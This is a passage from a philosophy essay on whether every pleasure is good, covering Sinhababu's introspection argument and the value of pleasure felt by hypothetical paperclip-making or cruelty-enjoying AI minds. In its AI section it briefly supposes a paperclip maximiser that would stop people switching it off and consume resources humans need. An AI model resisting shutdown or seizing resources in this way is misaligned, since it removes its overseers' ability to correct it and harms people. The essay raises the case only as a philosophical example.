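The fourth premise rests on arithmetic. Suppose people hold 1,000 moral beliefs and 400 of them are false. If ordinary moral intuition produced 950 of the beliefs, at least 350 of those must be false, even if the other 50 are all false. But a process that produced only ten of the beliefs could have got all ten right. Sinhababu thinks one such process exists, so he rejects the fourth premise and avoids the conclusion.

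Sinhababu relies on phenomenal introspection, which means attending to an experience to find out what it is like. When we look at a lemon, we can tell that our experience of yellow is bright. In the same way, he says, we can tell that an experience of pleasure is good. When he occasionally doubts this, he eats or drinks something pleasant and is convinced again. He thinks evolution made introspection reliable, because creatures that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have formed useless beliefs about their surroundings and died. On his view, the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of this.

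If everyone can tell by introspection that pleasure is good, we need to explain why some people believe certain pleasures are bad. Sinhababu's example is a person who feels guilt or disgust about sex. Introspection inclines this person to think the pleasure is good, but the guilt or disgust is stronger. Sinhababu doesn't mention sadists, but presumably he would say the same about people who condemn the pleasures of cruelty.

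His remarks about war also apply to cruelty. He thinks that feelings such as delight represent things as good, and that they are accurate only when the thing itself involves pleasure or leads to it. Someone delighted by the outbreak of a war therefore usually misrepresents it, because the war will bring mostly suffering. On this account, a torturer's delight misrepresents the torture as good, but the delight is itself good because it is a pleasure.

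Sinhababu says that hedonism will feel wrong even to hedonists, just as an optical illusion looks the same after we have learned the truth. The comparison makes his view look slightly stronger than it is. We know that the two lines in an illusion are equally long because we can measure them. Through introspection we can find that a torturer's delight is pleasant, but Moore already accepted that without concluding that the delight is good.

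### Whether introspection is more trustworthy than moral intuition

The disagreements Sinhababu lists may not be about cruelty in the relevant sense. Telemachus thought that the women deserved to die. We disagree with him about servants, sex and punishment, but Broad claimed that it is bad to enjoy undeserved misfortunes, and few societies seem to have recommended enjoying them. In the same book of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus stops his nurse from crowing over the dead suitors, saying it is unholy to boast over slain men. But he also tells her to rejoice silently, and he thinks the suitors deserved to die, so the poem is weak evidence for either side.

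Sinhababu can answer that widespread agreement may come from widespread error, so the critics can't rely on agreement alone. He gives the example of looking after elderly parents, which everyone may favour only because parents bring up children. Similarly, every society has an interest in raising children who don't enjoy hurting their neighbours, whether or not the enjoyment is bad in itself.

But Sinhababu treats disagreement about pleasure more leniently than other moral disagreement. When Puritans and ascetics condemn some pleasures, he attributes their verdicts to guilt and disgust rather than concluding that introspection is unreliable. A critic can defend moral intuition in the same way, by saying that habit and excitement kept the crowds at the Colosseum from seeing that their enjoyment was bad. If we can defend introspection by attributing its apparent failures to other causes, we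 need a reason not to do the same for intuition.

Sinhababu trusts introspection more than moral intuition because we can check introspection's record. We are usually right about whether we are in serious pain or whether a noise seems loud. His later essay *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* compares introspection to Galileo's telescope, which people could trust about the moons of Jupiter because it was right about distant things on Earth. Moral intuition has no comparable record. This difference is real, and it is probably the best part of his case.

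However, Sinhababu rejects a similar defence of intuition. Some philosophers say that we know moral truths through the same faculty as truths of mathematics and logic, and that its success with mathematics is a reason to trust it about right and wrong. He replies that reliability on one subject doesn't help if people are plainly unreliable on another. Testimony is generally trustworthy, but not a compulsive gambler's testimony about the next spin of the roulette wheel. He can say that introspection hasn't failed in this way, since people who attend to a harmless pleasure mostly agree that it is good. But they don't mostly agree about cruel pleasures, so introspection doesn't yet have a good record on the cases in dispute.

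A hedonist might instead hold that our intuitions are generally reliable. *Reviving Hedonism* (Fanciullo 2020) proposes that our intuitions about what is good for us track what we have found to lead reliably to enjoyment. If most people have found that spite leaves them feeling worse, their sense that cruelty does nobody any good would be fairly accurate about what usually happens, but not about the sadist who enjoys himself. This may explain why people doubt that cruelty benefits the cruel person, but it doesn't explain why they think that the more a sadist enjoys himself, the worse things are.

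So a hedonist can consistently trust the judgement "this peach is giving me something good" and distrust the judgement "his gloating is bad", because the first is better supported. But the claim that every pleasure is good goes far beyond the judgement about the peach.

### From one pleasure to every pleasure

The claim that every pleasure is good covers all actual and possible pleasures, and nobody can introspect all of them. Sinhababu extends the claim from his own pleasures to other people's by arguing that if someone else has *exactly* the experience he is having, their experience must have the same intrinsic features. This seems right, but a sadist watching a flogging isn't having the same experience as someone eating a peach. The argument applies to the sadist's pleasure only if the two experiences have something in common and that common element is what is good.

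Sinhababu thinks that all pleasures share a hedonic tone. Looking at a lemon is very unlike looking at a sunny sky, but both experiences are bright, and in the same way a massage and a promotion both feel good. Nelson (2020) also holds that all pleasures feel fundamentally alike. Sprigge thinks instead that each enjoyable experience has its own sort of pleasurableness, which couldn't occur with any other sort of experience. If he is right, a person who has never enjoyed cruelty has never felt what is pleasant about it, and can't tell by introspection whether that pleasantness is good. Sinhababu says that if pleasures do feel good in fundamentally different ways, each has its own kind of goodness, but he can't know that about a pleasure he has never felt.

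This objection is weaker than it looks, because most of us know what a mildly cruel pleasure feels like. We have enjoyed hearing a pompous colleague mispronounce a word, or watching the police stop a driver who had just overtaken us. That pleasure does not obviously feel different from the pleasure of hearing good news about ourselves. Critics do better to concede that cruel pleasures feel good in the way other pleasures do, and question whether that feeling makes them good.

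Suppose a woman gloats over a friend's divorce. It feels good, though she wishes it didn't. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield (2023), in *The Axiology of Pain and Pleasure*, point out that English speakers use "good" as a synonym for "pleasant", as in "the soup tastes good". So when she says that gloating feels good, she may mean only that it is pleasant, which no critic denies. On Goldstein's definition, she should also find in the pleasure some reason to want it. When she gives up a second slice of cake for her health, she knows she is missing something, but she may not think she loses anything when she stops gloating.

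A sadist would probably think he had a reason. A realist will say that guilt hides the reason from the woman, and a critic will say the sadist only imagines he has one. Introspection can't settle whether the realist or the critic is right, because the woman and the sadist are both sincerely reporting what they find when they attend to the pleasure.

In *Pleasure and pain*, Goldstein (1989) called the claim that all pleasure is good in itself an eternally valid principle. In a passage that LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield quote, he argues that pleasure is good because it is pleasurable, and not because of some further quality that a pleasure might lack. Since every pleasure is pleasurable, every pleasure must be good.

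This doesn't follow if pleasurableness makes a pleasure good only under certain conditions. Striking a match makes it light, but not in a vacuum. Someone who had only struck matches in ordinary rooms wouldn't discover that they need oxygen, however closely he watched the flame. Likewise, someone who has attended to many harmless pleasures may know that each was good without knowing whether a cruel one would be. His experience fits equally well with Goldstein's view that pleasure is good unconditionally and Ross's view that pleasure is good unless something such as cruelty prevents it.

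LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield go further than Ross and deny that any pleasure is good in itself. They think we notice that pleasure and goodness usually go together and wrongly conclude that one guarantees the other. Their example is an assassin who enjoys the difficulty of a long shot much as a mountaineer enjoys a hard climb. They say his pleasure makes the killing worse, but if the pleasure were good in itself, it should make the killing better. A follower of Moore can reply that a good part may make a whole worse, so the example alone doesn't refute the claim that every pleasure is good.

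They also criticise theories such as Feldman's, which adjust a pleasure's value to suit its object. They ask how anything could adjust the goodness of the assassin's pleasure unless it was good to begin with. The match example suggests an answer. In a vacuum, a match never lights, so nothing has to put it out. Likewise, on Ross's view, cruel pleasure was never good, so nothing has to take its goodness away.

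Their examples of pain raise a related doubt about introspection. Mountaineers talk of "Type 2 fun", which is hateful at the time and fun only in retrospect. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield say that climbers seek out this misery and don't think it bad, although they know exactly how it feels. If so, people can attend to an unpleasant feeling without finding it bad. Sprigge would probably say of climbers, as he does of masochists, that their pain can belong to a larger experience that is pleasant overall. But a climb that is hateful while it lasts isn't pleasant overall until it is over, so climbers still pose a difficulty for anyone who thinks that the value of an experience is obvious to the person having it.

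Realists can avoid the question of conditions by claiming that pleasure and goodness are the same thing, which Sinhababu defends in *Naturalistic Arguments* as the simplest conclusion. Chemists similarly say that water is H2O although nobody has tested all of it. But if someone brought them a jar of what looked like water and said it was made of something else, they would test it before repeating the generalisation. The critics say that cruel pleasure is a sample of pleasure without goodness. Sinhababu can't use the identity of pleasure and goodness to discredit their report, because he has to discredit the report before he can assert the identity.

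Even if Sinhababu does discredit it, his argument doesn't establish everything Bentham believed. He holds only that a situation is better *to the extent* that it contains more pleasure, and in the first paper he says we should doubt other moral facts, not deny them. So someone who accepts his argument should think the torturer's 50 units of pleasure are good, and be unsure whether, as Hurka believes, the torturer's malice is a separate evil that subtracts 75.

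The result depends on how likely this person thinks Hurka's view is. If they give it one chance in ten, they should subtract 7.5 on average, so the torturer's state of mind is worth +42.5. If they give it two chances in three, they should subtract 50, and the pleasure and the malice cancel out. Sinhababu says in a later essay that when we know nothing else about a belief, our confidence in it should match how often the process that produced it is right. By that rule, someone who thinks that moral intuition is right about cruelty three times in four would subtract 56.25, and would expect things to have been better if the torturer had felt nothing.

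## Artificial minds that enjoy pointless or cruel ends

Bentham and his critics argued about human pleasures, but some people who write about the distant future now ask the same questions about machines that might one day replace us. Their usual example is an AI that makes paperclips. Arun's *Let's make paperclips!* describes a very capable AI whose only objective is to make as many paperclips as it can. Even if it hated no one, it might stop people from switching it off, and then turn everything within reach, including the resources humans need, into equipment for making paperclips.

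Machines that filled the universe with paperclips would be a catastrophe for humanity. But suppose there were trillions of these machines and every new paperclip delighted them. Some utilitarians argue that such a future might not be bad overall, because happiness matters just as much whoever feels it and whatever they are happy about. Others find it absurd that a universe full of paperclips could count as a success because the machines enjoyed making them.

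One can also ask whether pleasure is good in itself when a machine enjoys others' suffering. Hedonists can usually object to human cruelty because it does harm, and to trivial hobbies because they keep people from better ones. In principle, a designer could choose what a machine enjoys, how intensely it enjoys it and whether it can ever hurt anyone, and so could build machines to which neither objection applies.

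### Goals, reward signals and pleasure

An AI can make as many paperclips as possible without enjoying them. It only has to predict how many paperclips each action would lead to and take the action with the highest number. A chess program chooses its moves in roughly this way, and we don't infer that it likes winning.

An AI doesn't have to enjoy its rewards. In one common kind of training, a program scores the AI's behaviour and adjusts the AI to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score is the reward, and the rule that produces it is the reward function. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the idea that a being is happy when its reward function is satisfied. Wireheaders get pleasure by stimulating their own brains directly. If the idea is right, an AI that made paperclips would be happy. The post asks anyone who finds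 this acceptable to imagine a switch with two positions, labelled "pleasure" and "pain", and to consider whether they still care.

Moving the switch to "pleasure" does nobody any good, and neither would a warehouse full of switches set the same way. A hedonist can agree, because hedonists value the feeling of pleasure, not a label or a score. The post also claims that other beings' experiences have value only so far as they resemble human experience. The switch example doesn't support this, because the problem there is that the switch feels nothing, not that its feelings are unlike ours.

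Evidence of feeling is harder to find in machines than in animals. One commenter on the post argues that a rat probably enjoys electrical stimulation of its brain, because its brain chemistry resembles that of a happy human and it acts as if it wants more. A computer program has no brain chemistry, and a program trained on rewards will go on seeking them whether or not it feels anything. Whether any AI system has feelings is unsettled, and Arun mentions his machines' inner lives only with the qualification "if they had any". But we can suppose that the paperclip makers do feel pleasure and ask what that pleasure would be worth.

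We also have to suppose that these minds take pleasure *in* the paperclips. An engineer might build a machine that feels a pleasant warmth whenever a paperclip drops into the tray but never connects the two. The paperclip would cause the pleasure without being its object. On a theory such as Feldman's, a pleasure is worth less when its object doesn't deserve it, but the only object here would be the warmth, which people enjoy too. So an engineer could avoid the objection to worthless pleasures by building machines that feel good, but not about anything in particular.

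### Paperclips or nothing

DataPacRat started a thread on the discussion site LessWrong called *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* Readers must choose whether all life and intelligence dies except for one AI that makes paperclips, or the AI dies as well. DataPacRat also asks how the AI compares with a single bacterium, a population of trilobites and a population of australopithecines, early relatives of human beings.

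Many of those who prefer the empty universe do so because the AI might prevent life from evolving again or destroy life on other planets. One contributor's preference depends on the assumptions. If life might evolve again, he prefers the empty universe. If life could never again arise naturally, he prefers the AI, because it might make copying errors and eventually turn into something worthwhile. If nothing worthwhile could come of the AI either, he goes back to the empty universe, because he doesn't want the AI to turn interesting things into paperclips.

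Some of those who prefer the AI aren't thinking about its pleasure either. One likes the idea that paperclips, a human invention, would be a memorial to humanity. Another thinks the AI would have to solve difficult problems in physics, and he would like a descendant of humanity to solve them.

To find out whether the AI's pleasure has value, we need to leave all of this out. Suppose that the universe would otherwise contain nothing but dull rock for ever, that the machines never discover anything interesting, and that none of them is ever in pain. (Real machines of this kind might cause a great deal of pain. Animals seem to have evolved pain because it guides their behaviour, and machines that didn't care about suffering might build workers that feel it for the same reason.) A hedonist can then argue as follows:

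1. A universe in which unfeeling machines turn rock into paperclips is neither better nor worse than a universe of rock.
2. If the machines enjoyed making the same paperclips, their universe would be better.
3. So a universe of machines that enjoy making paperclips is better than a universe of rock.

Anyone who thinks that paperclips are worthless should accept the first step. The second step applies the case of the man who sorts buttons on a larger scale. He benefits from an afternoon with his buttons even though he achieves nothing. If a machine really feels the same enjoyment, it is hard to see why it wouldn't benefit from its paperclips. A critic might say that only living things can benefit from pleasure, but that objection concerns machines, not pleasure in pointless things.

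Ross and Hurka can both accept this argument, because neither thinks a pleasure needs a worthy object to be good. On the joint necessity model of Adams and Kagan, nobody benefits from enjoying something worthless, so the second step is false and the machines' universe is neither better nor worse than rock. A critic who wants to say it is worse needs a different argument.

One contributor to *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* thinks a paperclipper is worse than nothing because its life isn't worth living. He finds an AI that wants to obsess about paperclips roughly as repugnant as a cow that wants to be eaten. We probably recoil from the cow because we imagine somebody bred her to want this for his own convenience. We might object in the same way to an engineer who made minds love paperclips because he wanted cheap stationery, but that is an objection to what he did. Once the minds exist,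 they may still be better off enjoying their work than not.

Another contributor is tempted to choose the empty universe for fear that, if one paperclip maker has a little value, somebody will argue that enough paperclip makers are worth more than some small number of humans. But someone who prefers Haydn's life to the oyster's, however long the oyster lives, already denies that enough small goods must outweigh a large one. He can say the same about the machines without pretending that one machine's pleasure is worthless.

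Somebody might also think that no universe can be better than an empty one, because only the absence of suffering matters. On this view the paperclip makers' delight would have no value, but neither would Haydn's, so the disagreement is about all pleasure rather than pleasure in making paperclips.

### A future with other things in it

Almost everyone would prefer a future full of friendship, art and discovery to one full of paperclips. A hedonist can agree if the first future also contains more pleasure, but it might not. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* compares simulated people with players in an online game. If a hundred players are far apart, the server needs to track only one connection for each. If they meet, each player's computer also has to show what the other 99 are doing, which adds 9,900 things to track. Simulated friends would likewise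 have to form ideas of one another, so simulating people who live alone might take much less computing power.

Suppose a power station can run either a town of 100 simulated people, who each get 30 units of pleasure a day, or 1,000 solitary paperclip makers, who each get 20. The town would have 3,000 units a day and the paperclip makers 20,000, so a hedonist would judge it much better to run the paperclip makers. A hedonist could say that the grass counter wasted his time because he could have had more pleasure with friends. But the same reasoning implies that running the town, where people have friends, wastes electricity that could produce more pleasure.

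A critic can say that pleasure in paperclips is worth only a tenth as much as pleasure in friendship. Then the paperclip makers' pleasure is worth 2,000, and the town is better. But if each paperclip maker needed half as much electricity, the station could run 2,000 of them, and their pleasure would be worth 4,000. Someone who would prefer the town however little electricity the machines needed could give the same answer as for Haydn and the oyster, so this preference isn't evidence that the machines' pleasure is worthless.

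The post also describes simpler ways to produce pleasure. A computer could simulate the moment when a man proposes to his girlfriend and she says yes, and repeat it forever without simulating the rest of the relationship. The most efficient method might even be to simulate one excited butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold, over and over. The post argues that if we wouldn't then want to fill the universe with butterflies, pleasure isn't what we fundamentally care about. Similarly, someone who cared about people's welfare would lose interest in economic growth if they discovered that it had stopped improving welfare.

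This is a good argument against the view that only pleasure matters, but a poor one against the universal claim, because the butterfly's enjoyment may be good even if a universe containing nothing else would be a terrible waste. To avoid filling the universe with butterflies, a utilitarian could say that pleasure is valuable only as part of something like a human life, which contradicts the universal claim. But the post points out that this might imply that some animals' pleasures don't matter. Most people think that a real butterfly in a garden is a little better off if it enjoys the nectar, assuming that butterflies enjoy anything.

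The question has practical consequences for anyone who thinks we should let machines replace us. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that we should, once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are much better than ours. He thinks we ought to make future generations' lives much better if we can do so without giving up much ourselves, even if this affects who those generations are. Artificial creatures could be wise, caring and healthy forever, and might need fewer resources than we do. He doesn't want anyone to force the change on people. Humanity could have fewer children in each generation until it died out.

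Shiller might not welcome the paperclip makers, because he doesn't say that a life is better whenever it contains more pleasure. He grants that a life without obstacles to overcome might be "happy but meaningless". He also thinks we would lose something of value if we used all the Earth's resources to make identical creatures, however good their lives were. He assumes that we could avoid passing on our own cruelty.

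But if we combine Shiller's argument with Bentham's view of what makes a life good, the best successors are those that produce the most pleasure per unit of electricity, and they might be paperclip makers. Shiller says that sceptics can treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. A critic of hedonism can likewise treat the paperclip makers as a reason to reject Bentham's view.

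Even people who value the machines' pleasure may not want them to control the universe. Some compare AIs to our children and think we should be happy for them whatever they choose, but an AI might be more like a soft drinks company that goes on maximising its profits after all its customers are dead. We might owe such a machine kind treatment and still not want it in charge. If it cares about paperclips and not about pleasure, it will produce pleasure only when that helps it make paperclips, and it would get rid of its own enjoyment if it could make more paperclips without it.

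Few people try to fill the universe with happy beings either, and we breed most farm animals to eat them. But people can oppose being replaced without claiming that the machines' pleasure is worth less than ours, just as parents can want their own children to live without thinking them better than other people's.

Arun suggests that a paperclip civilisation might be more interesting than it sounds. The machines would need vast amounts of steel and energy, so they would have to do science and travel between planets. Their creative work might require play and art, and machines with different software might learn to cooperate and form something like friendships. He compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors only for reproduction but also produced music and friendship.

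On an object-dependent view, the value of the machines' pleasures would depend on why they enjoyed what they did. If a machine enjoyed solving a problem in metallurgy for its own sake, its pleasure might be as good as a human scientist's. If it enjoyed solving the problem only because the solution would lead to more paperclips, its pleasure would be like that of a man who enjoys reading poetry only because it will impress a possible lover.

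### Machines that enjoy suffering

Suppose instead that the machines enjoy other beings' agony. They might torture living people or run detailed simulations of people being tortured. Since we have supposed that machines can feel pleasure, we can hardly rule out that simulated people can feel pain. To be sure that nobody suffers, we need the machines to watch something like a film, with screaming figures that have no inner lives.

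If the victims are real, a hedonist counts their pain against the machines' pleasure. But anyone with enough computers can copy a program, whereas the Romans had to build a larger amphitheatre to seat a larger crowd. If one victim's torment counts as −100 and each machine's enjoyment as +5, a million copies watching the same victim bring the total to +4,999,900, which on Bentham's view is far better than an empty universe.

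The hedonist can reply that films would be better still. If the machines can't tell the difference, an engineer can replace the victim with a fake and raise the total by 100. So a hedonist has a good reason to deceive the machines, but no reason to stop them from enjoying what they see.

When a person enjoys cruelty, a hedonist can object that the pleasure may lead to more cruelty, or to misery afterwards. But a hedonist has no objection left when machines enjoy cruelty to fake victims, because there may be nobody for them to hurt, and an engineer can make sure that they never feel guilty or bored and never want a real victim. The machines are in the position of Smart's deluded sadist, and Smart would prefer their universe to an empty one. His explanation of why sadists repel us might still be right, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with the machines.

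This affects which machines a hedonist should build. Suppose that the same amount of electricity could run 1,000 machines that love music or 1,001 machines that love watching fake torture, and that each machine would get 10 units of pleasure a day, for a total of 10,000 or 10,010. If there is nobody the machines could hurt, a hedonist has to choose the ones that love fake torture. In practice, a sensible hedonist would worry that the engineer had made a mistake and that the cruel machines might find somebody to hurt, and ten extra units is not much to gain for that risk. But these are doubts about the engineer's work, and if he has made no mistake, many of us would still choose the music, even though it gives slightly less pleasure.

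Our conclusion about the music also follows from most object-dependent views, because on those views delight in suffering is bad on balance, or at least not good, whether or not anyone really suffers.

Artificial minds raise a problem for Hurka's view that hardly matters with human beings. He counts even malicious pleasure as good as pleasure, and thinks that loving an evil is less evil than the evil itself. So if an imaginary victim's pain would count as −100, a machine's love of it must subtract less than 100. An engineer who turned the machine's delight up to 5,000 units would create a state of mind worth more than 4,900. People who accept this result for a sadist laughing at a stubbed toe may well object to it for a machine in ecstasy over torture.

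The table compares the machines' universe with an empty one, and with a future that contains the same amount of pleasure plus friendship, knowledge and art. It assumes that there are no real victims, that Feldman would give paperclips a low but positive score, and, for Adams and Kagan, that a universe is good only if it benefits somebody.

| View | Delight in paperclips, compared with nothing | Delight in fake torture, compared with nothing | Either delight, compared with the richer future |
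|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham | Better | Better | Equally good |
| Mill | Better | Better | Worse |
| Feldman | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Adams and Kagan | No better | No better, perhaps worse | Worse |
| Ross | Better | No better, perhaps worse | Worse |
| Hurka | Better | Worse, unless the delight is intense enough | Worse |

### Who decides what is pointless

The contributor who compared the AI to a cow says that its life isn't worth living by *his* standards, and asks what other standards he could use. He gives its pleasure little value because it enjoys things he dislikes. Another contributor answers sarcastically that he likes chocolate ice cream and therefore refuses to buy his friends vanilla or strawberry.

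The first contributor objects that a friend might ask for cocaine. But we refuse to buy a friend cocaine because it may ruin his life, and paperclips don't ruin the machine's life. The ice cream example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a pleasure is worthless just because he wouldn't enjoy it himself, but not to Aristotle or Adams, who would say that some things deserve enjoyment more than others, no matter who likes them.

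Those who discount a machine's pleasure in paperclips have to explain why paperclips are so unworthy of it. People collect luxury watches that tell the time no better than cheap ones, and it isn't obvious that wanting another watch is worthier than wanting another paperclip. A critic might say that watches are beautiful and ingenious, but a collector may enjoy only the fact that he owns forty of them. If his pleasure is worth something, the machine's may be too.

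A commenter on *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* gives another reason to be careful. If humans had no sense of humour and somebody invented one, many people would probably see no value in it and think of laughter as a pointless noise people make when a story ends unexpectedly. The commenter thinks they would be wrong, and that we might be equally wrong about pleasures we can't feel. The post's author replies that humour has no value in itself and just happens to be valuable to humans. Someone who thinks this can still prefer a future with jokes to a future with paperclips. But he is then reporting what he cares about, so he can't tell a machine that jokes are more worth enjoying than paperclips regardless of what anyone cares about.

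Letting the machines judge the worth of what they enjoy would be no better. By their own standards, paperclips are excellent and fully deserve to be enjoyed, and machines that enjoyed agony could judge agony the same way. If each mind sets the standard for its own pleasures, no pleasure loses value because of its object unless the mind is ashamed of what it enjoys. The view that a pleasure's value depends on its object therefore has to assume that some things are worth more than others, even if some minds disagree and could never be persuaded.

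Some hedonists hope that highly intelligent minds would not disagree for long. They argue that a machine that really understood what bliss is like would give up all its paperclips for more of it, and that one that really understood agony couldn't be indifferent to it. Sprigge similarly claims that anyone who fully grasps the value of a pleasure must to some degree want it to exist. Critics reply that a machine could predict everything people do when they are happy or in pain without wanting anyone to be happy. A machine that loved paperclips could also say that people who don't want to make them haven't understood how wonderful paperclips are.

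Even if these hedonists are right, a machine that gets its bliss from paperclips has no need to change unless it can learn to feel the same bliss without them. Some intelligent humans are sadists, which is evidence that understanding agony isn't enough to make a mind hate it, though a hedonist can say that these sadists don't fully understand what their victims feel.

Critics can condemn the cruel machines without answering most of these questions. The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who gave the example of humour grants that a species devoted to torturing children could have a perfectly consistent morality, and that no experiment would prove it wrong, but hedonists already agree that the children's pain would be bad. Only a critic who calls the machines' delight in paperclips worthless needs a ranking of paperclips, watches, jokes and friendships that holds for every possible mind.
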